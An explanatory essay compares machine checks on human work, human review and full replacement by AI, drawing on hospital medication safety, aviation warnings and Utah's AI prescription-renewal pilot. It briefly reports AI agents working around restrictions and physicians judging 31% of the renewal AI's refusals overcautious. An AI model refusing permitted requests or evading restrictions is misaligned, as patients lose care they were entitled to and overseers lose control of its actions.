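# Automated checks on human work versus full replacement: which way of deploying AI is safer?

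## Three ways to divide work between a person and a machine

An organisation that brings artificial intelligence (AI) into its work can have people keep doing the work while the machine looks for their errors, or it can have the machine take the work over. This choice affects how many harmful errors get through and how well people can watch what is going on, correct it and stop it. Hospitals, factories and carmakers faced versions of this choice long before modern AI, so much of the evidence comes from machines that follow simple fixed rules.

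Three arrangements cover most cases. In a *machine check*, a person does the work and a machine looks for errors in it. In *human review*, a machine does the work and a person approves or corrects it. In *replacement*, a machine does the work and no person reviews each case. Hospitals have tried all three for giving patients medicine, so that task is convenient for comparing them.

### One dose, three arrangements

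Barcode medication administration is a machine check on a nurse's work. Before giving a dose, the nurse scans one barcode on the drug's package and another on the patient's wristband. A computer compares both with the physician's order and warns the nurse if something does not match. The computer monitors only this match, while the nurse monitors everything the barcodes leave out, such as whether the patient looks worse than this morning. The nurse can always withhold the dose and, in the usual design, can also give it despite a warning. The practice is close to universal in the United States. *Evidence briefings on interventions to improve medication safety* (2021), an Australian government publication, cites a 2014 survey in which 93.7% of 325 American hospitals reported using it.

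Some hospitals now use human review to run infusion pumps, the devices that drip a drug into a vein at a set rate. Nurses used to key in the drug, dose and rate by hand. Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, describe an 11-hospital American group where a barcode scan sends the physician's order, already approved by a pharmacist, straight to the pump. The settings appear on the pump's screen, and the nurse checks them and can stop the dose by not accepting them. This removes about 86% of the keystrokes, and with them many chances to mistype, but it changes the nurse's job from entering settings to monitoring the machine. When a software upgrade broke the link, the rate box on the screen stopped filling in. Staff noticed and reported it, and the pump data then showed more than 900 failures in two weeks. A plausible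 wrong number would be harder to spot than an empty box, and the standing worry about human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

The best hospital example of replacement is insulin dosing. *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* (Boughton, Bally and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 43 ward patients in Cambridge and Bern who were receiving nutrition through a tube or a drip. In 21 of them, a sensor under the skin measured glucose, and every 12 minutes an algorithm recalculated the insulin they needed and reset the pump without anyone approving the dose. Built-in safety rules capped the flow and suspended it when glucose fell to 4.2 mmol/L or was dropping fast. If the sensor failed, an alarm alerted the ward or the research team, and after 30 minutes without data the pump returned to a preset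 rate. Nurses still took their usual blood readings, so people continued to monitor the patients but not each dose.

These patients spent 68.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 36.4% for those on conventional injections, and neither group had an episode of severe low glucose. The difference is large, but the trial was small and the task was unusually well suited to automation, with one measurable quantity, feedback within minutes, and an obvious response when a reading looks dangerous. Few other drugs on a ward have all three advantages. The review *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults* reports that even for insulin, regulators have approved automated systems only for outpatients, and hospital trials remain few.

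Real workplaces mix these arrangements. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is a standard reference on automation. It divides a task into taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allows a different degree of automation at each stage. It also warns that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as in the example of the nurse at the infusion pump.

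A single product can also move from one arrangement to another. In January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic began renewing certain prescriptions for Utah residents. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a plan in which physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. In the middle phase, the reviewing physician can telephone the patient but can no longer stop the renewal.

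### What happens in a barcode scan

The barcode scan is a useful example because most of the vocabulary for judging any machine check applies to it. A physician prescribes a medicine, a pharmacist enters the prescription, and it appears in the electronic medication administration record, which lists what each patient is due. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008), a study of five American hospitals, describes what the nurse does next. She scans her badge to log in, fetches the medicine and checks its label against the record by eye. Then she scans the package and the patient's wristband, gives the dose and documents it.

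After the scans and before the dose, the computer matches the package against the order and the order against the patient to confirm what nurses call the five rights: right patient, drug, dose, route and time. A mismatch sets off a sound, a message on the screen, or both. The nurse can then correct the problem by finding the right drug or patient, or she can override the alert, enter a reason and carry on. A central database logs every alert, override and dose.

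The nurse is still supposed to read the label. The scan is meant to be a second check, so if the nurse stops reading labels and relies on the scanner's alarm, only one check remains.

### How to measure a check

Suppose that the nurses in a hospital make 100 errors in giving medicines. (The numbers here are invented.) *Coverage* is the share of the work that actually passes through the check. If nurses scan 90% of doses, about 90 of the errors meet the scanner. The *detection rate* is the share of those errors that the check flags; at 80%, it flags 72. The *heed rate* is the share of correctly flagged errors that the person then corrects; at 75%, that makes 54. The *interception rate*, the share of all errors caught and corrected before they do harm, is the product:

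interception rate = coverage × detection rate × heed rate = 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54

Although each of the three figures is fairly high, their product is little more than half. The formula also assumes that errors are as common in scanned doses as in unscanned ones. If nurses skip the scan mainly in emergencies, when errors may be more likely, the true interception rate is lower than the product.

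Coverage is easy to overlook, but low coverage can make an otherwise good check ineffective. In *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff*, Grailey, Hussain and colleagues (2023) found that nurses at a London hospital had not scanned 68.7% of scannable doses over five weeks. Even if the scanner had been flawless and the nurses had obeyed every alert, the check would have caught fewer than a third of the errors in those doses. Other medicines, such as those patients had brought from home, were outside the system. Coverage can also differ by type of error, because nurses scan the package and the patient's wristband separately. On the busiest of the three wards examined for scanning, nurses scanned 39.4% of medicines but only 18% of patients, so the check was much more likely to catch a wrong drug than a wrong patient.

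A *false alarm* is an alert about work that was correct. In an example from Koppel and his colleagues, a pharmacy sends a 20 mg tablet for a 10 mg order, and the nurse correctly gives half the tablet and overrides the alert. An override therefore doesn't prove carelessness. The important measure is *precision*, the share of alerts that point to a real error.

Precision can be low even when the check is good, because errors are rare. If 50 of 10,000 scanned doses are wrong, a check that flags 80% of the wrong doses gives 40 useful alerts. If it also flags 2% of the 9,950 correct doses, it adds 199 false alarms, and precision is 40 out of 239, or about 17%. Staff who override nearly every alert would then be right about five times out of six, which could easily make overriding a habit.

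Published override rates may not show how often nurses ignore warnings. Koppel and colleagues found overrides for 10.3% of some 308,000 doses, but they counted every dose that a nurse documented without a confirming scan, including those where no scan was possible. Nurses attributed about 93% of these overrides to a barcode that was missing, damaged or would not scan. Most of the 10.3% is therefore a loss of coverage, and the figure provides very little information about the heed rate.

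All of this arithmetic also applies to an AI check, but the numbers from barcode readers do not, because a barcode reader compares two codes exactly and an AI's check is much looser.

### Notices, alerts and hard stops

Designers can also choose how forcefully a check intervenes. A *passive notice* puts information on the screen and requires no response. An *interrupting alert* stops the work until the person responds. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) built both versions of a recommendation for a particular type of drug for hospital patients with heart failure. The interrupting version appeared when a clinician entered an order, and the passive version sat in a sidebar of the patient's record.

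A *hard stop* blocks an action until someone resolves the problem. A Yale University review quoted in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* defines it strictly, as one that either prevents the action altogether or lets the user go ahead "only with the external override of a third party". The review calls an alert a soft stop if the user can pass it by entering a reason. By these definitions, the barcode warning is a soft stop. It can be weaker in practice, because a nurse who leaves the computer cart in the corridor will not see it.

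Making a check more forceful should make people heed it more often, but it doesn't help the machine detect more errors, and it makes each false alarm more harmful. A mistaken notice in a sidebar takes only a glance to read, whereas a mistaken hard stop keeps the right drug from a patient until somebody with authority releases it. A hard stop also changes who is in charge, because the nurse still does the work but the machine can block it.

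### Slips and mistaken judgements

A nurse who means to give the drug on the order but picks up the box next to it has made a *slip*, an error in carrying out a correct intention. A physician who misjudges how ill a patient is and prescribes a drug that the patient's failing kidneys cannot clear has made a *mistaken judgement*, even if everyone who handles the order afterwards carries it out perfectly.

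Barcode scanning catches only slips made after the order is written, because it checks the drug against the order. If the order calls for a harmful drug, the scanner will report that drug as a match.

An AI check could in principle catch both kinds of error by comparing the order with the diagnosis, blood tests and notes, but only if it has access to them. Researchers writing about the Utah service in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, say that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They note that public documents do not show that the service has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, although some medicines on its list need blood tests for safe use.

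Anyone can settle a barcode mismatch by looking at the label, but an AI's objection to a treatment is an opinion. The physician may reject it for good or bad reasons, and it may take weeks to learn who was right, if anyone ever does. Evidence from barcodes is therefore a fair guide to AI that compares work with a settled record, but a much poorer guide to AI that offers a second opinion.

### Why the choice is a practical one in 2026

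For most skilled work, replacement used to be hypothetical because no machine could do the job. That has changed quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the AI evaluator METR that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave simplified accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants and to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. The model scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. Barton works for Mercor, which sells services to AI developers, and the tasks were well defined, but the gap is too wide to depend on details of the method.

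The models are weaker on less well-defined work. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the everyday tasks of the writers' research group, such as graphic design and project planning, and the best model averaged 65%. Replacement is therefore a realistic option for a growing list of tasks, but still a poor one for many whole jobs.

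In Utah, the move has been contested even for a task as routine as a refill. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt in March. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic puts its agreement with physicians at 97%. But the renewals that physicians reviewed included 13 with safety concerns where both reviewers disagreed with the AI, and an agreement rate doesn't show which side was right in the remaining 3%, or how much harm an error there would do.

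Supporters of the two arrangements disagree partly about how much safety is lost by keeping people at work. The loss is small if machine checks catch most errors and people heed the warnings, but it may be large if coverage is patchy and staff click through the alerts. They also disagree about whether a person still adds anything to a strong AI. Someone whose errors differ from the machine's can catch what it misses, but a reviewer who is simply worse at the task may overrule it when it is right. A third disagreement is about control. People who do the work themselves keep their knowledge of it and their standing to refuse, which is an argument for machine checks. Those who favour replacement can answer that one machine with a complete log and an off switch is easier to supervise than several hundred tired nurses.

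## The case for machine checks on human work

Supporters of machine checks argue that people and machines make different mistakes, so when a machine checks a person's work, an error should get through only if both miss it. They also argue that machines are better suited than people to long hours of monitoring, that a competent worker is still in place if the check breaks, and that the worker still makes the final decision and keeps a job worth having.

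### Two imperfect layers

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, quantifies the first of these ideas. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. The test's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none got past 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this judges the model as if it worked alone. Suppose a researcher finds 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI finds 70%. Both miss a hazard in 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of cases, so together they find 94%. An AI that found 60% would still raise the total to 92%.

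The argument relies on people and machines failing for different reasons. A researcher at the end of a long day overlooks things, and after months of routine work may stop seeing a bad practice as dangerous. Fatigue and routine don't affect a language model in these ways. Radpour therefore projects the biggest gain for a tired night-shift worker who finds only half of the hazards, with the AI raising the total to 85%.

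Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the AI is as likely to find a hazard the person missed as one the person found. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit depends on independence but does not measure it. Independence is plausible for errors caused by lapses of attention, which the model does not have, but less plausible for hazards that are hard to recognise. A model that learned its chemistry from human writing may share the gaps in human knowledge, and a wrong label on a bottle can mislead both the person and the model.

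An AI's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value as a check, because that value also depends heavily on how much its errors overlap with the person's. Out of 100 hazards, the person finds 80 and misses 20. If the errors are independent, an AI that is 70% accurate finds 14 of those 20, which gives the 94%. But an AI with the same accuracy could find 62 of the hazards the person found and only 8 of the ones they missed, for a total of 88%. It could also find all 20 or none of them, so the total could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

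The 94% also depends on the person acting on every correct alert. Radpour calls this "AI adherence" but leaves it out of the calculation. If the AI flags 8 of the 20 missed hazards and the person acts on half of those alerts, the total is 84%, a gain of 4 percentage points instead of 14. The night-shift figure is especially doubtful because it depends on someone too tired to notice half of the hazards still responding to every warning. If that person acted on half of the warnings, the total would be 67.5% instead of 85%.

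### How many errors remain

A general formula includes all of these conditions:

remaining errors = human error rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate × heed rate) + errors caused by obeying false alarms

The product inside the brackets is the interception rate. In Radpour's example, coverage and the heed rate are both 100% and false alarms do no harm, so the formula gives 20% × (1 − 0.70) = 6%.

For a less ideal case, suppose that people get 10% of their tasks wrong, that 90% of the work passes through the check, and that the check detects 80% of the errors it meets. Leaving false alarms aside for the moment, the results at two heed rates are:

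- at 50%, 10% × (1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50) = 6.4% of tasks are still wrong
- at 90%, 10% × (1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90) = 3.5% of tasks are still wrong

The same machine is much more useful in the second case. If people heed only half of the alerts, even a detector that never missed an error would leave 5.5% of tasks wrong. Getting people to heed more alerts can therefore prevent more errors than improving the detector. Trials can measure how often people heed alerts in practice, and hospitals have run many.

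The detection rate in the formula must be measured on errors that people actually make. A benchmark score is not a substitute, nor is a test on planted errors if they are easier to spot than real ones. A barcode scanner might catch every wrong package planted by a tester but none of the harmful orders that physicians write. A fair test would run the check in the background, with its alerts hidden, while people finished their work. Experts would then identify the cases that were wrong and count how many the check had flagged. The result would apply only to that workforce and that model, because changing either could change which human errors the check catches.

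Radpour treats false alarms lightly, as "operational friction", but they can lead to accidents. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA paper on automating airliner cockpits, describes one. In November 1976, a Texas International DC-9 was about to lift off from Denver when its control column began to shake, the signal that the wings are about to lose lift. The airspeed and nose angle were normal, and both pilots had experienced false warnings of this kind before, but they abandoned the takeoff at about 150 knots. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and was severely damaged, and some passengers were injured.

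The harm from false alarms depends on whether the worker can tell them from real ones. If the worker cannot, and each false alarm obeyed turns correct work into an error, the check does more harm than good once over half of its alerts are false. In the example above, the check would reach that point if it flagged about 9% of the correct work it examined. A nurse who can settle an alert by reading a label can benefit from a check with far lower precision. An AI that questions a diagnosis needs higher precision, because its alerts are harder to verify.

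### Why the machine should do the monitoring

Human review of AI work also puts two layers between an error and its harm, so supporters of machine checks need a reason to prefer having the machine check the human. They usually argue that people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study lapses of attention. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a clock-like dial in single steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

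*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper about the operators of industrial plants, concludes from these experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so automatic alarms must do the monitoring. Mackworth's results were milder. Performance fell by only a tenth, and he found that breaks, shorter sessions and feedback all helped.

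Bainbridge also argues that even an attentive operator can't verify a computer's decisions as they happen. Companies install the computer because it makes decisions faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. This is a serious objection to human review of a machine that outperforms its reviewer.

Wiener and Curry point out that designers can automate control and monitoring separately. Automating control leaves the pilot to monitor the computer, while automating monitoring lets the pilot keep flying as the computer monitors them. In a later article, Wiener argued that the traditional advice to have people monitor automatic devices needed rethinking, and that people should return to a more active role, with computers supporting their decisions.

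The crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972, which Wiener and Curry also describe, supports this view but shows a difficulty with it. The aircraft was on autopilot while the crew tried to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on. They didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that they were slowly descending, which is the sort of failure one would expect from people monitoring a machine. But a machine was monitoring the altitude too, and the cockpit recording includes its warning chime, which the crew did not react to.

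The best evidence for machine monitoring in aviation comes from the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are flying dangerously close to the ground or descending too fast. The United States Congress made it compulsory in 1974. Pilots complained about its frequent false alarms, but Wiener and Curry report a sharp fall in collisions with terrain after its introduction. By the time Wiener published *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* in 1993, such accidents had virtually disappeared in the United States. The device may not explain the whole decline, because regulators also banned casual conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, partly in response to the same accidents. Still, Wiener reports large falls in the countries that required the device, so it probably made a substantial contribution.

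An AI check will rarely have such favourable conditions. It is clear when a plane is too close to the ground, and a pilot who pulls up unnecessarily usually loses only a few minutes. An AI that reviews a legal contract or a treatment plan has no equally clear signal, and needless changes may do more harm.

Machine monitoring also takes up some of the worker's attention. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Checks also accumulate, and Wiener and Curry counted 455 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 747, many of them added on the principle that each serious accident called for a new alarm. Each might have been worth having alone, but a pilot had to be ready for all of them.

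### What happens when the check fails

Supporters of machine checks argue that if a check fails unnoticed, the worker still does the job as before, whereas a replacement system that fails has no worker to back it up. This argument holds as long as people work as carefully with a check as they would without one.

Two American airline accidents suggest that people may stop checking their own work when a machine also checks it. In August 1987, the crew of Northwest Flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The warning device for this mistake stayed silent, for reasons investigators never established, and the aircraft crashed just after takeoff. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) also describes a Delta accident at Dallas in which the warning failed. In both cases, the crew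 should have checked the settings before takeoff and apparently had not. Billings cites incident reports suggesting that, after years of reliable service, pilots had come to use these backup warnings as their primary alert.

The accidents fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a crew can forget the flaps whether or not it trusts the alarm. A case in Wiener's report shows how easy it is to read too much into such events. A commuter aircraft without an altitude alerter climbed past its assigned altitude, and the co-pilot blamed the captain's subconscious dependence on the alerter in his previous aircraft. The captain said he thought he had clearance to 10,000 feet. If so, he would presumably have set an alerter to 10,000 feet, and it would not have warned him in time.

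Accident reports also leave out the flights on which a crew forgot the flaps and the alarm worked. To measure how much less care people take when a machine checks their work, researchers would have to compare the errors people make before the check intervenes with the errors they make when they know there is no check.

The formula at least shows how much reduced care would matter. Suppose the check leads people to relax, and their error rate rises from 10% to 13%. If they heed 90% of its alerts, 4.6% of tasks would still be wrong after the check, compared with 3.5% if they had stayed as careful as before. That is still less than half of the original 10%. The human error rate would have to exceed 28% before the organisation was worse off than with no check, or about 16% if people heeded only half of the alerts. Moderate relaxation is therefore tolerable while the check works. But when the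 check fails without anyone noticing, the error rate is 13%, compared with 10% if it had never been installed.

Wiener describes defences against error as a series of "imperfect, cascaded filters". For a takeoff without flaps, he lists six, from the crew's own procedures to people outside the cockpit who might notice. Multiplying the filters' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if their errors are independent, as in Radpour's example, and if adding one filter doesn't make the people behind the others less careful.

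To avoid hidden failures, Bainbridge says automatic systems "should fail obviously". The infusion pumps failed obviously when their rate box went blank after a software upgrade, and staff noticed. An AI check that has become worse at detecting errors may show no sign except fewer alerts, which staff could easily take for good news. Bainbridge warns that operators would stop trusting a system that was occasionally made to fail on purpose to keep them alert. Regular tests with known errors, run by someone other than the people doing the work, seem a better way to find out whether the check has become worse.

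### Who decides

When a machine checks a person's work, the person can reject its advice. Wiener and Curry observe that if a computer had controlled the aborted takeoff at Denver, the decision would have rested with "some distant software designer". They predicted that pilots would always make the actual decisions, partly because the decisions were too complex to program. That reason is much weaker now, but their other reasons, including legal liability and social pressure, still apply.

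Giving people the power to reject false alarms also lets them ignore real ones. In July 1978, the captain of an Allegheny Airlines jet approaching Rochester, New York, received three ground proximity warnings and continued to land, although company procedures required the crew to act on them. The warnings were correct, unlike the one the pilots obeyed at Denver. The jet crossed the start of the runway at 184 knots, 61 knots above the proper speed, and ran off the far end, seriously injuring one person.

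The Denver crew had the authority to continue but only a split second to decide, and Wiener and Curry thought the pilots probably had little choice but to believe the alarm. In their design guidelines, they accordingly recommend giving operators information that lets them test an alarm quickly and accurately. Most of the work that AI might check, such as prescriptions, accounts or software, allows minutes or hours to investigate an alarm. That time makes the authority to decide more useful, so the argument that the person keeps the decision is stronger for this kind of work than it was for the cockpit, provided that employers allow people the time.

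### Jobs and bargaining power

The economic argument for helping workers instead of replacing them rests partly on safety. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that a tool has to be nearly flawless to automate a task, but not to help an expert. A stethoscope improves a physician's diagnoses without being right every time. They add that AI is less trustworthy on its own than conventional software because it doesn't follow fixed rules. This is a good reason for caution where models still often make mistakes, but a weaker one for tasks such as Barton's accounting exercises, where the model made none.

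The three economists call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Workers whose expertise an employer needs can ask for better pay. They are also in a better position to refuse an unsafe instruction, which makes the argument relevant to oversight.

An AI tool can keep people at work and still make their training less valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance. One directs untrained people through each repair, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. The other preserves the value of training, because it suggests tests and procedures to a trained technician, who still needs experience to use it. A machine check could have either effect. It might let experienced staff take on harder cases, or it might catch so many beginners' errors that employers stop paying for experience.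 Acemoglu and colleagues regard only technologies that create new tasks for people as unambiguously good for workers, and catching errors in existing tasks does not obviously qualify.

Other economists doubt that "pro-worker AI" is a useful category. Joshua Gans writes that he still does not know what it is after reading the paper. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, takes up his critique and argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for governments to steer. Both objections concern economic policy, and a hospital could accept them and still find that a machine check made its patients safer. But the economic benefits are less secure than the safety benefits. Acemoglu and his co-authors concede that leading firms expect larger returns from automating expertise than from making it more valuable. An employer might therefore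 install a check to reduce errors and still replace the workers once the machine could do the job.

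## The case for replacing the worker

An employer whose machine can find a worker's errors will probably ask whether the machine could do the work itself, as factory robots and some driverless cars already do. Supporters of replacement argue that this can be safer as well as cheaper. Whether they are right depends on how well the check works, how often and how badly the machine fails, and whether a worker is available.

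### The limits of a check

A machine check can prevent an error only if the worker uses the check and then acts on its warning. The London nurses left most doses unscanned, so the check could not catch errors in those doses. The Rochester captain landed despite three correct warnings.

These limits also reduce the benefit of better technology. With the same figures, each percentage point added to the detection rate adds less than half a point to the interception rate. When the machine does the work itself, the public gets the full benefit of any fall in its error rate. Replacement should therefore become safer relative to checking as AI improves, unless workplaces also get better at using checks.

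Replacing the worker removes fatigue and distraction as causes of error, along with the risk that a worker will dismiss a correct alert. But machines have other failings, and AI agents sometimes work around restrictions. Removing human weaknesses is a reason to expect fewer errors, but only measurement can show whether errors actually fall.

### The break-even error rate

The formula for errors remaining under a check gives the standard that a replacement has to meet. Replacement produces fewer errors when:

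machine error rate < human error rate × (1 − interception rate) + errors caused by obeying false alarms

In the earlier example, where people got 10% of tasks wrong and false alarms did no harm, the machine must get less than 6.4% of tasks wrong if the interception rate is 36%, and less than 3.5% if it is 65%.

A machine that outperforms an unaided worker may therefore still do worse than a worker with a good check. Barton compares an AI model with unaided accountants, which is the lower standard, although a model that made no mistakes would meet both.

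A machine with a 5% error rate would make fewer errors than a worker with the poorer check, but more than a worker with the better one. If coverage is 90% and the detection rate is 80%, replacement and checking result in the same error rate when people heed about 69% of correct alerts. A workplace where staff ignore most warnings therefore has a good argument for replacement, but fixing the warnings might work even better.

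A machine that can do the work well should also be good at checking it, which makes replacement harder to defend. Suppose a worker and a machine make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The worker gets 100 wrong, the machine gets 50 wrong, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 5 cases. They disagree in 140 cases, and the machine is right in 95 of those and the worker in 45.

Replacement leaves 50 errors. Keeping the worker to reconsider each disagreement leaves fewer only if the worker settles more than 95 of the 140 disagreements correctly, or about 68%. A worker who accepts every correction does no better than the machine alone. If the machine gets only 10 decisions wrong, there are 108 disagreements, and the worker must settle more than 99 of them correctly, or about 92%. The worker therefore has to be better at recognising the machine's rare mistakes as the machine improves.

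### Weighing errors by their harm

Counting errors treats a late prescription and a fatal dose as equal. A better comparison multiplies the number of errors of each kind by the harm one such error does, and adds the results.

Suppose that over 10,000 tasks, a worker with an automated check makes 340 minor errors and 10 serious ones, while a machine that replaces the worker makes 170 minor errors and 30 serious ones. The machine makes 43% fewer errors in total, but it does more harm if a serious error is more than 8.5 times as bad as a minor one. If a serious error is 100 times as bad, the worker's errors do as much harm as 340 + 1,000 = 1,340 minor errors, and the machine's do as much as 170 + 3,000 = 3,170, more than twice as much.

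Weighting errors by the harm they cause can also favour the machine. A cautious system that refuses many safe requests may have a high error rate but do little harm, if a person deals with the refusals promptly. Making it less cautious would reduce these errors but might let through more of the dangerous requests.

### When workers are scarce or expensive

All these comparisons assume that a worker is available. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and research associating not taking prescribed medicines with about 125,000 American deaths a year. For people who would otherwise go without care, even a machine that performs worse than a physician could be an improvement.

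Suppose that 1,000 people need a service, but workers with automated checks can serve only 700 of them. At a 3.5% error rate, the workers make about 25 errors, and 300 people go without the service. A machine with a 5% error rate could serve everyone and make 50 errors. Replacing the workers with the machine would do less harm overall if going without the service were, on average, at least a twelfth as harmful as an error. But keeping the workers and using the machine only for the other 300 people would also serve everyone, with about 40 errors. A shortage of workers is therefore a good reason to use a machine for the people they can't serve, but a weaker reason to replace them.

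Patients may still be able to get care without an AI. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's authorisation, and Doctronic, the company behind the state's AI renewals, sells video visits with a physician for $39. Its AI can renew only existing prescriptions, so it can't help someone who has never managed to see a prescriber. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem of missed medicines to difficulty getting them. But that figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, whom a quicker renewal would help little.

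The argument from cost is that an employer who keeps a worker and adds an automated check pays for both. Suppose the checked worker costs $20 more per task than the machine alone. If the machine gets 4.5% of tasks wrong and the checked worker 3.5%, keeping the worker prevents one error in every 100 tasks, at a cost of $2,000. If the machine's error rate falls to 3.6%, preventing an error costs $20,000, and if it falls below 3.5%, the checked worker costs more and makes more errors.

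A hospital might pay $20,000 to prevent a death, but few firms would pay that much to prevent a misdirected parcel, and a firm that did could lose business to cheaper rivals. Even the hospital might prevent more harm by spending the money on something else. This argument holds only if replacement saves the wages, and it saves less than it seems to when the machine passes many difficult cases to people.

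### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is a well-documented attempt to move towards replacement in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows the AI to issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals for about 190 medicines for common conditions. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

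A patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The system compares the photo with records of dispensed prescriptions from the Surescripts network. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

Only the last of the pilot's three phases is replacement, and physicians still audit a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals during it. In the first phase, physicians review every renewal in advance. This phase was originally meant to cover 250 patients in total, but a stricter rule now applies to each group of medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this rule and states that the office must approve the move to the second phase.

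Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase, so the published results are evidence about human review. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months and that the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic's figure of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first or a second physician approved it. The second physician looked only at cases where the first had withheld approval, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and relied on information the AI had gathered. The state has since begun an independent review.

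The AI declined to recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these decisions too cautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients whose requests were safe, but the company would need to show that dangerous approvals did not increase.

The refusals limit the savings too. If every refusal went to a physician and the proportions stayed the same, 1,000 requests would produce 280 referrals. Auditing 5–10% of the 720 approvals would add 36 to 72 reviews. Under replacement, physicians would still review about a third of the requests.

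Officials have two reasons to be optimistic about safety. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also reports that Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it had analysed as "minor-to-moderate" at most. These ratings account for severity but exclude cases in which the AI and the physician made the same mistake. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone can't establish that the AI is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

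Supporters reply that ordinary renewals often involve little scrutiny. In its memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes physicians working through queues of requests without reviewing each patient's recent tests in much depth, although it concedes that national data on this are scarce. An AI that asks every patient about side effects might be more thorough. But the office also acknowledges that a patient's full record is most useful for long-term illness, which is the pilot's main focus. For example, a hospital may have stopped a drug that still appears active in the dispensing data.

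The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or hold a free telehealth appointment before a renewal. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they decline, because a strict requirement would exclude some of the people the service was meant to reach. It also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records mattered most. But the same memorandum proposes lab results and physician visits for patients on certain blood thinners and a diuretic, which suggests the original list was not cautious enough. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

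Professional bodies have objected from the start. In January, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Perrone reports that the board requested a halt in March, but its letter is dated 20 April.

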